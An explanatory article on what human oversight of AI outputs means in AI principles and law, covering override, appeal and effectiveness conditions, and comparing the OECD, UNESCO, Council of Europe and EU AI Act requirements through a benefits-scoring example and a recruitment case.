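# Human understanding and override of AI outputs in AI principles and national rules

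## What it means to oversee an AI system's output

Human oversight of an AI system is monitoring by a person who can judge its outputs and intervene. An output is anything the system produces for use, such as a score, classification, recommendation, text, decision or action. Many statements of AI principles and a range of laws require such oversight where an output can seriously affect someone's life. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Ben Green's analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world, some of which limit fully automated decisions while others require human discretion. Most of these rules rest on the expectation that people can understand the output and can override it, which means replacing it with their own decision before it takes effect.

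*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give the job to particular people and train them for it, so an employee who happens to spot a mistake is not yet an overseer. The researchers judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

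Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to score applications for housing support. The software company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The office is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The system scores how likely each applicant is to qualify, from 0 to 100, and recommends refusal below 40. A caseworker, who is the overseer, opens the file, sees the score and the recommendation, and signs the decision. The applicant is the affected person. A bank that uses AI to score loan applications and has a loan officer sign the decisions works in the same way.

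### Override, reversal, stop and appeal

Suppose a self-employed roofer applies. He qualifies, but his income varies from month to month, and the system gives him a 22. If the caseworker sees the problem and grants the benefit anyway, she has overridden the output, and it does not affect him.

If the refusal letter has already gone out, she can no longer override the decision. She can only reverse it, which means undoing it after it has taken effect. Back payment may restore the money, but not a tenancy he has lost in the meantime. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, concentrates on real-time oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because a person can still prevent the harm at that stage.

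Neither act helps the next roofer who applies. If self-employed people keep getting low scores, someone may have to stop the system altogether. The caseworker often lacks permission to do that, and once the system is stopped, the office must score every application by hand or let the queue grow.

An appeal differs from all of these because the affected person starts it. To ask for a fresh review of his case, the roofer has to know that a system played a part in the decision, and he needs reasons he can dispute and somewhere to take the dispute. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. In *Human rights in the loop*, the computer scientist and government adviser Tom Crick (2026) argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the same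 system as the operator's controls but serve a different purpose. An office can have excellent override controls and still give applicants no way to object, while even a good appeals process helps only the people who use it.

The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg made similar distinctions at a 2025 research seminar, which *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises. She separated human approval of outputs, monitoring with the option to intervene, correction, the stop button, and examination after someone contests a result. She noted that the EU AI Act's oversight duties cover only some of these.

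Different people may do these jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs; systemic oversight, where someone studies results in bulk and has the system retrained or redesigned; and compliance oversight, where someone enforces legal and contractual duties. The caseworker can reverse one roofer's refusal, but an analyst with six months of refusals is much better placed to notice that the system marks down self-employed people as a group.

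### In the loop and on the loop

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" recur in nearly every discussion of oversight. A human in the loop must act before any output takes effect, while a human on the loop can intervene in a system that acts by itself.

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test to distinguish them, based on what would happen if the person were removed. If the process could then produce no effective output, the person was in the loop. If it would still produce its output by default, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden that output, the person was on the loop. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

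The test separates two arrangements that are adjacent levels on an older, well-known scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. The difference matters in the benefits office when the caseworker is ill, because no decisions go out under an approval rule, whereas a 48-hour veto rule lets every wrong refusal go out after 48 hours.

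A person on the loop can also work at different times. She may watch decisions as they are made and veto them, which Baum and Laux call synchronous involvement. Her involvement is asynchronous if she audits last week's decisions and has the threshold changed, which affects only future applicants. It is anticipatory if she sets limits beforehand, for instance that the system must never recommend refusal for someone with irregular income, and revises them as results come in. Only synchronous involvement can change the decision in front of her. A review can be delayed and still be synchronous. If the office holds all letters until a Friday review, that review is synchronous because no letter has taken effect.

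Baum and Laux show that having a person approve every decision (in the loop) is not always safer than having a person monitor the system and intervene when needed (on the loop). If the caseworker clicks "approve" on every file without reading it, she is fully in the loop, but applicants get the same decisions the system would have made alone, a little later. For Baum and Laux, a human overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. Approving files unread meets none of these requirements. They add that a well-prepared person on the loop, which is what they take Article 14 of the EU AI Act to demand, may protect people better than a perfunctory approver.

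Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as an on-the-loop role, so a caseworker is never an overseer merely because her signature is necessary. This seems to exclude a caseworker who reads the roofer's file and refuses to follow the score, which most people would call oversight. Much of this conflict disappears because, as Baum and Laux note, the label depends on where one takes the process to end. She is outside the process if it ends with the score, which the system produces without her and she can reject, but she is part of it if it ends with the signed decision. One person can hold both roles, and Gaube and colleagues allow for this too.

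Holding both duties can create a conflict, though. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. These duties conflict when fairness would mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. A caseworker who must close files quickly and also check the scores faces a similar conflict. Baum and Laux suggest a second, independent overseer at another level, or an interface that shows where the caseworker's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither removes the conflict.

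A caseworker's causal position also does not settle how independent her judgement is. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose long use of a warning system has changed their sense of which patients are in danger, and who relies on that sense even when overriding the system. A caseworker who has worked with scores for five years may likewise have come to see irregular income as a warning sign in itself.

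### Four conditions for effective oversight

The caseworker needs more than a place in the process. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

**Causal power** is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much of it an overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence. A "disagree" button on the caseworker's screen is a pseudo-option if the payment software uses only the score, because she can then foresee the roofer's refusal but not prevent it.

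**Epistemic access** means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would follow. She does not need perfect knowledge. She lacks access if the screen shows "22, refuse" but not the income figures behind the score. She also lacks it if she can tell that the score is wrong but has never learned that she is allowed to depart from it.

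Automation bias can undermine this condition even when all the information is on the screen. It is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking because a system produced it. It is especially likely when the system is usually right, because a person can then reasonably turn her attention elsewhere. The EDPS cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms significantly less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

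**Self-control** means that the caseworker can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues are concerned with states of mind that weaken this ability, such as severe lack of sleep or the inattention that a very dull job causes in a normal person. At the end of a double shift, the caseworker may have the right button and figures in front of her and still overlook the roofer's file.

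In restating the four conditions, the EDPS replaces self-control with "agency". The change is substantial because the EDPS's discussion of agency includes employees who leave a bad output alone because they fear the consequences of intervening. Such an employee may be rested and attentive but still be deterred by pressure at work.

The last condition is **fitting intentions**. The overseer must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. A caseworker who only wants to empty her queue does not meet this condition. Neither does one who makes the override itself a danger by using it to refuse applicants from a group she dislikes when the system scored them highly.

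The EDPS illustrates this condition with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. This was only partly a failure of the employees' intentions, because management had set the targets.

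Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, and they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, the caseworker whose button does not work is not morally responsible for failing to prevent the roofer's refusal, even though her signature is on it. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" in a given office.

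### What the person is there to do

The four conditions assume that the overseer is there to reduce risk. Lawmakers also put people into automated processes for other reasons, often without saying which. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), identifies nine roles for these people, applied here to the caseworker.

| Role | Why the caseworker is there |
|---|---|
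| Corrective | To catch factual errors, allow for unusual circumstances and counter bias |
| Resilience | To take over or halt the process when the system breaks down |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | To treat the applicant as a person and not as a data record |
| Accountability | To bear responsibility or liability |
| Stand-in | To show that the office has done something about the risks of automation |
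| Friction | To slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | To keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | To enter information and explain results to applicants |

Crootof and colleagues illustrate the corrective role, the one most people think of first, with MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread and, if no answer came, began taking money from tax refunds and wages, all without a person involved. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. This suggests that review helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, review was a weak safeguard, since nearly half the findings that went through it were false.

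Each role needs different powers, so a design that suits one can fail another. The caseworker must be able to change the result to correct errors, but to give honest reasons she only needs insight into how the system reached it. An office could therefore meet the justificatory aim by training her to explain scores well, without giving her any way to correct them. Crootof and colleagues note that if the aim is only to have someone to blame, her presence may be enough, even if she has no power. They borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for outcomes she could not affect.

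Speed causes similar trouble. A mandatory pause before each refusal serves the friction role, but it also makes an applicant who needs rent money wait longer. Some roles are not meant to improve accuracy: a lawmaker might keep a human decision-maker out of respect for applicants even if she makes more mistakes than the system. Crootof and colleagues also warn that professions with jobs to protect tend to present themselves as error-correctors. If errors were really the concern, a better system might be the answer. They argue that lawmakers should state which role they want the person in the loop to serve, since otherwise nobody can tell whether that person is succeeding, but they do not say which role should take priority.

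### Meaningful and effective oversight

Rules and guidance often ask for oversight that is "meaningful" or "effective". Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, but the EDPS distinguishes them. To the EDPS, oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved in a way that improves the quality of decisions, and has the power and position to do more than monitor as a formality. Oversight is effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm.

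The two definitions overlap, since both mention better decisions. The useful difference is between what the caseworker can do and what results. She may study every file carefully and have real authority, yet still miss a fault that shows up only across thousands of cases. Her oversight would then be meaningful but have little effect. The opposite concern is more common in policy debate, and Crick quotes a blunt version from the Joint Committee on Human Rights: "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". "Meaningful human involvement" is also a legal standard in data protection law, where it helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated. The EDPS says that its own document offers no legal interpretation.

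Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effect to expect from oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the caseworker takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, she finds the system's wrong scores and decides whether to override them. In synergy, caseworker and system together do better than either would alone. This requires her to leave correct scores alone as well, because overriding one adds a mistake the system had not made.

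## What international principles ask for

Discussions of a duty of human oversight usually refer to four international texts. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, issued its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* the same year. The member states of UNESCO, a United Nations agency, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. The most recent text is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in Vilnius.

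Of the four texts, only the treaty can be legally binding, and it binds states, not the benefits office or the company that sells the scoring system. The texts also differ on who should understand an AI system and what that person can then do about it.

| Text | Who should understand | What they should understand | What people can override or correct | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, as revised in 2024 | Affected people and stakeholders generally | That they are dealing with AI; what it can and cannot do; where feasible and useful, the data, factors or logic behind an output | A system that risks undue harm or shows undesired behaviour | Nobody; governments make a political commitment |
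| EU expert group | Users, affected people, regulators | That AI is in use; its abilities and limits; the reasons for a decision with significant impact | A decision by the system; where necessary, a whole operation | Nobody |
| UNESCO | Affected people and the public | That AI informed a decision; the reasons for that decision | A decision affecting someone's rights, through a staff member able to correct it | Nobody; states apply it voluntarily |
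| Council of Europe | Affected people and authorised bodies | That they are interacting with AI; enough to contest a decision | No override clause; affected people can contest a decision and complain | States that become Parties |

### Who has to understand what

The roofer may know that the office used AI to score him. He may also know roughly how the scoring works, or why he got a 22. Only the last of these would help him much in disputing the score.

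All four texts address telling people that AI is in use. The OECD wants people to be aware of their interactions with AI systems, including at work. UNESCO wants people to know when a decision is "informed by" AI, which includes a refusal that a caseworker signed. UNESCO's wording fits the roofer's case better because he never interacts with the system.

International principles are more cautious about asking for the reasons behind a single output. The OECD recommends plain information about those reasons "where feasible and useful". UNESCO wants a meaningful explanation to accompany the decision, unless the effect is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. Under the Council of Europe treaty, states must ensure that affected people get information "sufficient" to contest a decision that a system made or "substantially informed". Of the four, the treaty comes closest to a test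 of how much explanation is enough, because one can ask whether the affected person could write a proper objection with the information provided.

The caseworker who reviews an output gets much less attention. Neither the OECD's principles nor UNESCO's have a clause on what that person must understand. The EU expert group went further and held that users should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system to a satisfactory degree. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with its treaty gives the fullest description. It says that the people assigned to oversight should have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and that the system should respond to its operator and be unable to override its own built-in limits. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and the treaty's own article on the subject requires only "adequate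 transparency and oversight requirements", suited to the context and the risk.

The drafters also acknowledged that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached a particular result. They therefore treated transparency as a matter of degree, and suggested that in sensitive fields a list of the factors the system considers might be enough. For the roofer, such a list might read "income, household size, rent". He would learn that income counted, but not that the decision went against him because his income was irregular.

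### What people can override

The OECD's principles had no override clause until May 2024. The earlier version, in which the OECD (2023) had updated only the definition of an AI system, gave "capacity for human determination" as the safeguard but did not specify what the person could do. The 2024 revision replaced this phrase with "human agency and oversight". It also added a safety clause under which mechanisms should ensure that systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

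Repair would mean that the provider retrains the scoring system so that irregular income no longer lowers scores. Decommissioning would mean that the office permanently retires the system. The meaning of overriding is less clear, because the clause refers to overriding a system, while the caseworker who grants the roofer his benefit overrides only an output. The OECD's governments may have been thinking of her or of an engineer who takes manual control of a machine, but the wording fits the engineer better.

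In its background note, the OECD describes the new clause as providing for these steps "by human interaction", but the clause itself does not contain those words. Under a literal reading, an automatic cut-out would satisfy the clause.

The same revision changed the explanation that people should get. Under the OECD's earlier wording, people harmed by an outcome should be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Since 2024, everyone affected should get that information, and it should also cover the sources of the data. This is a gain for affected people, but the information is now called for only "where feasible and useful", and the clause on challenges no longer specifies what the information must contain. A provider that finds a score hard to explain probably has more room than before to leave it unexplained.

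The EU expert group had dealt with overriding more concretely in 2019. It distinguished a human in the loop, a human on the loop and a human "in command". The person in command decides whether, when and how to use a system, and can choose not to use it in some situations or ensure that someone can override its decisions. The group thought that human intervention in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. It argued that the less oversight people can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. None of the other three texts makes that trade-off explicit.

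UNESCO's remedy applies later, after a decision has been made, and is closer to an appeal than to an override. People should be able to make submissions to a designated staff member who is "able to review and correct the decision".

### Decisions that should stay with people

UNESCO's members also say that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may involve life and death or has an effect that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse". They add in a later paragraph that, "as a rule", people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems.

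The two passages differ in strictness and scope. "As a rule" allows exceptions, and some seem sensible, since a car that brakes automatically for a pedestrian cannot wait for a person to decide. The passage on final determination has no such qualifier and covers more decisions. The roofer's refusal threatens nobody's life, but it is difficult to reverse if he loses his tenancy because of it. On a plain reading, a person should then make the final decision. The caseworker's signature formally meets this requirement even if she never opened the file.

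UNESCO also separates ceding control from ceding responsibility. People may choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy" and give up control in limited contexts, but an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The benefits office could let the system approve straightforward applications without human review, and UNESCO would not object to that in itself, but the office would still be responsible for any wrong approvals.

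UNESCO asks states to make sure that responsibility can always be attributed to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". The word "existing" seems to rule out creating a legal personality for the AI system and blaming that. Some person or organisation must therefore answer for the decision, but this requirement doesn't specify which one. An office could still blame a caseworker who had no power over the decision, using them as a "liability sponge". UNESCO partly guards against this by tying each actor's liability to its role in the system's life cycle.

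### What the texts leave open

The principles mostly use general adjectives to describe how much people should be able to understand. The OECD calls for "meaningful" information, UNESCO for "meaningful" explanations, and the Council of Europe for "adequate" transparency. If an office sends a roofer a two-line note that names "income pattern" as a factor in a decision, a lawyer could argue that the note meets these standards or that it doesn't.

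Speed gets even less attention. No text sets a time limit for an override, and the OECD's "as needed" is the only hint of how quickly one must work. The Council of Europe's drafters accept human review before or after a decision. An office could therefore let every refusal take effect, review the files a month later and still call this human oversight. By then, the review could reverse the roofer's refusal but not prevent it.

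None of the four has a rule for cases where human review makes decisions worse. Suppose the system gets 5 applications in 100 wrong. The caseworker corrects two of these but overturns four correct scores, so seven applicants get a wrong decision instead of five. The Council of Europe's drafters listed a related problem, automation bias, among the sources of discrimination, but offered no specific remedy for it. Under UNESCO's principle of final human determination, the caseworker would stay in place whatever her record. A lawmaker would have to defend this on grounds other than accuracy, such as dignity.

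### National rules or international ones

The Council of Europe's drafters deliberately left most of these questions to states. They assumed that states "are best placed to make relevant regulatory choices", given their different legal systems and the range of uses, from welfare and credit to policing and asylum. This approach has merit because a review period that suits housing support would be useless in an intensive care ward, and each country already has its own courts and complaints procedures. General wording also makes agreement easier, and eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

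A state can comply with the Council of Europe treaty while changing very little. The treaty requires Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law may be enough, and its explanatory report counts administrative and even non-binding measures. Each state also decides what "substantially informed" means. Suppose the caseworker weighs the score against three other documents. Her government may hold that the score did not substantially inform the refusal, and the roofer then loses his claim to the information. In a neighbouring state, another roofer with the same file, assessed by the same software, might keep that claim.

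Duties also vary for private companies, because a state can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". A bank that scores loan applicants may therefore face looser duties than a benefits office. Providers also sell the same system in many countries, and buyers in countries with weak rules may never get a working override.

The legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* suggests a possible compromise, in which the treaty's general principles, including oversight, can guide the development of human rights standards. That might narrow the differences between countries, though probably slowly. The case for national rules still looks stronger for single outputs, provided that states write them, because what the caseworker needs depends so much on her office and her country's law.

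### Control of AI in general

In late 2026 several governments spoke about human control in a broader sense. On 30 November the UK's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four guardrails on which he wants agreement. The first is that AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends and stays away from bad actors. Other governments have yet to agree to the proposal.

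The first guardrail could also describe the caseworker's job, but Burnham was concerned about AI that improves itself without human direction. The government's AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that there are "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers want (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

Control of AI in general means that people can direct, limit or halt the technology and its development, whereas control of a single output means that the caseworker can stop one refusal. Developers and governments hold or lose the general kind. Either kind can exist without the other. A government might be able to shut down every benefit-scoring system in the country within an hour, while the roofer still gets a refusal because nobody opened his file. A caseworker who corrects every bad score still has no influence over a laboratory whose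 models design their own successors.

The choice between national and international rules depends partly on the type of AI system. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes some sense for self-improving models, since developers in several countries could build them. It makes less sense for benefit scores, since a benefit claimant gains nothing by waiting for the G20 to agree.

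Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two sides' accounts differ. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua reports no remark by Trump on AI. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The two had divided in much the same way at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), but they agreed then to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

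US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account contains no such agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

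Bessent's version comes closer to requiring control of single outputs, because it concerns particular decisions. But "involved" is a weak requirement. An officer who approves a list of targets in the morning is involved in whatever the system strikes that afternoon, and so is an officer who has ten seconds to object. UNESCO's "final human determination" would be a stricter standard, but it is voluntary. The Council of Europe treaty could bind a state, but it imposes no duty here because national defence is outside its scope.

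## The EU AI Act's duties on providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, makes human oversight a binding duty for particular companies and offices. Providers must build systems that people can oversee, and deployers must appoint people who are able to oversee them. This applies only to high-risk AI systems, which the Act subjects to special requirements because of how they are used. The duties do not apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and moved the first start date to 2 December 2027.

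### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product safety law. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, a list that includes hiring, policing and access to essential services. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The benefits office's scoring system would also be high-risk.

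Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot keep a system off the high-risk list by arguing that it only recommends and the caseworker decides. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to a passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). In the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the reasoning, a person's involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose or the area in which people will use it. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so adding it cannot remove a system from the category.

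Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems with a listed use if they pose no significant risk. A system can qualify, for instance, if it is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. A tool that checks a teacher's finished exam grades for inconsistencies might therefore be exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that automation bias can operate here as well. The teacher may change a correct grade because the software flagged it. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, no authority checks this before launch, and an exempt system does not have to meet the oversight requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to check their safeguards against automation bias before they claim the exemption.

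### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 sets out the oversight requirements. The 2026 amendment did not change its wording, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Such misuse arguably includes a caseworker approving files without reading them.

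Under paragraph 3, the provider can build an oversight measure into the system where technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the benefits office, the software might hold back every refusal until the caseworker has opened the income figures. Or the provider might recommend that a second employee review a sample of refusals each week, which helps only if the office can spare the employee. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the paragraph does not state a general preference for built-in measures.

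Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do with the system she gets:

- understand its relevant capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so that she can detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 22 means a 22 per cent chance that the roofer qualifies or only that he scored lower than most applicants
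- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which limits how far it has to go with each one. An insulin pump may need a stop control that works within seconds, while a slower procedure may do for software that ranks job applications overnight. Paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight, does not contain the phrase, so a provider can argue that an elaborate explanation tool would be disproportionate for its product, but not that effective oversight would be. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a provider that considers a modest measure proportionate will usually also consider it effective.

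The list matches well with two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, namely knowledge of the system and power over it. It does little for the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. For example, a provider has little control over whether a caseworker is tired.

### Two people for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, for example, one guard's confirmation is not enough to turn the visitor away. A second guard who confirms the match only because the first one did has arguably not verified it separately.

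A wide exception lifts the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force cannot exempt itself without a basis in law, and even an exempt force needs an overseer who can reject a match under paragraph 4. But a false match by the police can lead to someone being detained, which is a more serious harm than the stadium visitor's lost afternoon, so if many countries use the exception, the second check will be missing in some of the cases where it matters most.

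### From the instructions to the explanation

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), these must include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks, the oversight measures, maintenance needs and, if relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs.

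The Act qualifies the duty to provide some of the information that would help the caseworker most. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The provider might therefore state in the instructions that the scores are 94 per cent accurate overall but give no figure for self-employed people. It could argue that a separate figure was not appropriate, but that would be a weak defence for a system that scores people by their income.

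The deployer's main duty, in Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". A caseworker who fully understands an AI system's scores but needs her manager's consent to depart from one probably lacks the authority. "Support" could well include enough time, but the provision sets no minimum time per file.

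Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and they support the deployer's monitoring. If the deployer identifies a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. In the roofer's case, once someone has found the fault with irregular incomes, the office can use the logs to find the other applicants it affected and reverse their refusals.

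Article 86 gives affected persons a right to an explanation from the deployer. Punzi and colleagues describe this as clear and meaningful details of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The office can tell the roofer that his irregular income lowered his score only if it knows this, so his explanation depends on what the provider put in the instructions and on the screen. Article 86 doesn't entitle him to a new decision, so he needs a separate route of appeal to get the refusal changed.

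Laux and Ruschemeier point out that complying with all of these duties does not settle whether a decision is solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### A recruiter and a ranking

Punzi and colleagues, who include Italian university researchers and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, applied these duties to a recruitment system built on another company's language model. Their toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 and an annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. The system extracts information from CVs, converts it into numbers, scores each candidate against the job description and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

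Suppose 200 people apply for an engineering post and the system shortlists 20. One engineer's CV has two columns, and the system misses the one with her most recent job. It scores her 70.8 and ranks her 31st. The candidate in 20th place scored 71.2.

To understand this ranking, the recruiter first needs to know whether a 0.4-point difference is meaningful. The toolkit includes a question about how the provider tells deployers about candidates whose scores do not differ in a statistically significant way. She also needs a reason for the score. The language model may give the explanation "no recent experience", which accurately reflects the extracted data but is false about the engineer, and she could only discover the mistake by checking the original CV. An explanation may also fail to match the process that generated the output, so the toolkit includes a question about how the provider verifies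 that the two match.

Whether she can override the ranking depends largely on when she sees it. If the system shows her only the 20 shortlisted candidates, she can reject any of them but cannot reinstate the engineer, whom she never sees. Several of the toolkit's questions cover this problem, including at which stages oversight takes place, whether overseers can correct extraction errors or adjust rankings, and how the system records such changes. Another covers what happens to candidates already processed when someone stops the system. The Act does not prescribe a screen layout, but its duties and the toolkit's questions suggest the following division of work in this case.

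| Party | So that the recruiter can understand the ranking | So that she can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | What the model can do, its known limits and whether it is suitable for hiring | Notice of changes to the model, so that the provider can test the scores again |
| Provider of the recruitment system | What a score means, how accurate it is, which scores are too close to separate, and the extracted data next to the original CV | Controls for correcting data and moving candidates, a record of each change, and a way to stop the system |
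| Deployer | Training, and access to candidates below the cut-off | Time and permission to depart from the ranking, and a procedure for when two reviewers disagree |

The information in the table's first row is the hardest to get. The Act requires the model's developer to give the provider only high-level documentation. More detailed information, such as design choices and training methods, goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. A voluntary code of practice largely follows this division, and developers can protect trade secrets. The provider is still legally responsible for the finished recruitment system. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access, but Punzi and colleagues note that the AI Office has not yet published the model terms meant to help with these agreements.

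A provider can get around part of the problem by testing the model without access to its inner workings. It can remove one item at a time from a CV and see how the score changes, or submit CVs that differ only in a detail suggesting the candidate's background. But the results may be worthless once the developer updates the model, so the toolkit includes questions about logging the model's version.

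An employer can also become the provider without intending to. Data Protection Report gives the example of an organisation that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. A human resources department that sets up a general-purpose assistant for this job may then have to supply the instructions and controls and do the testing itself. Dividing the work among several linked tools does not avoid these duties, since the draft guidelines treat the tools as one system if their combined purpose is high-risk, according to Arthur Cox.

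The toolkit is a way to collect evidence. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated it with users of a real recruitment system, and they did not involve job applicants in its design. A provider could answer all 488 questions and still not know whether a busy recruiter would find the engineer ranked 31st.

### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14(4) takes a cautious approach to automation bias. It requires providers to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system's output, but does not expressly require overseers to rely on it less.

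Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat a notice as enough to meet the Act's requirement on automation bias. A provider could add a line to the screen telling the caseworker that scores may be wrong, and do nothing more. The caseworker would then know about automation bias but might still accept the score in her eightieth file of the day without checking it.

The Act also mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, although the provider controls only some of its causes. Psychological research links automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and whether people have to answer for the result, as well as to screen design. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the benefits office decides how many files the caseworker gets.

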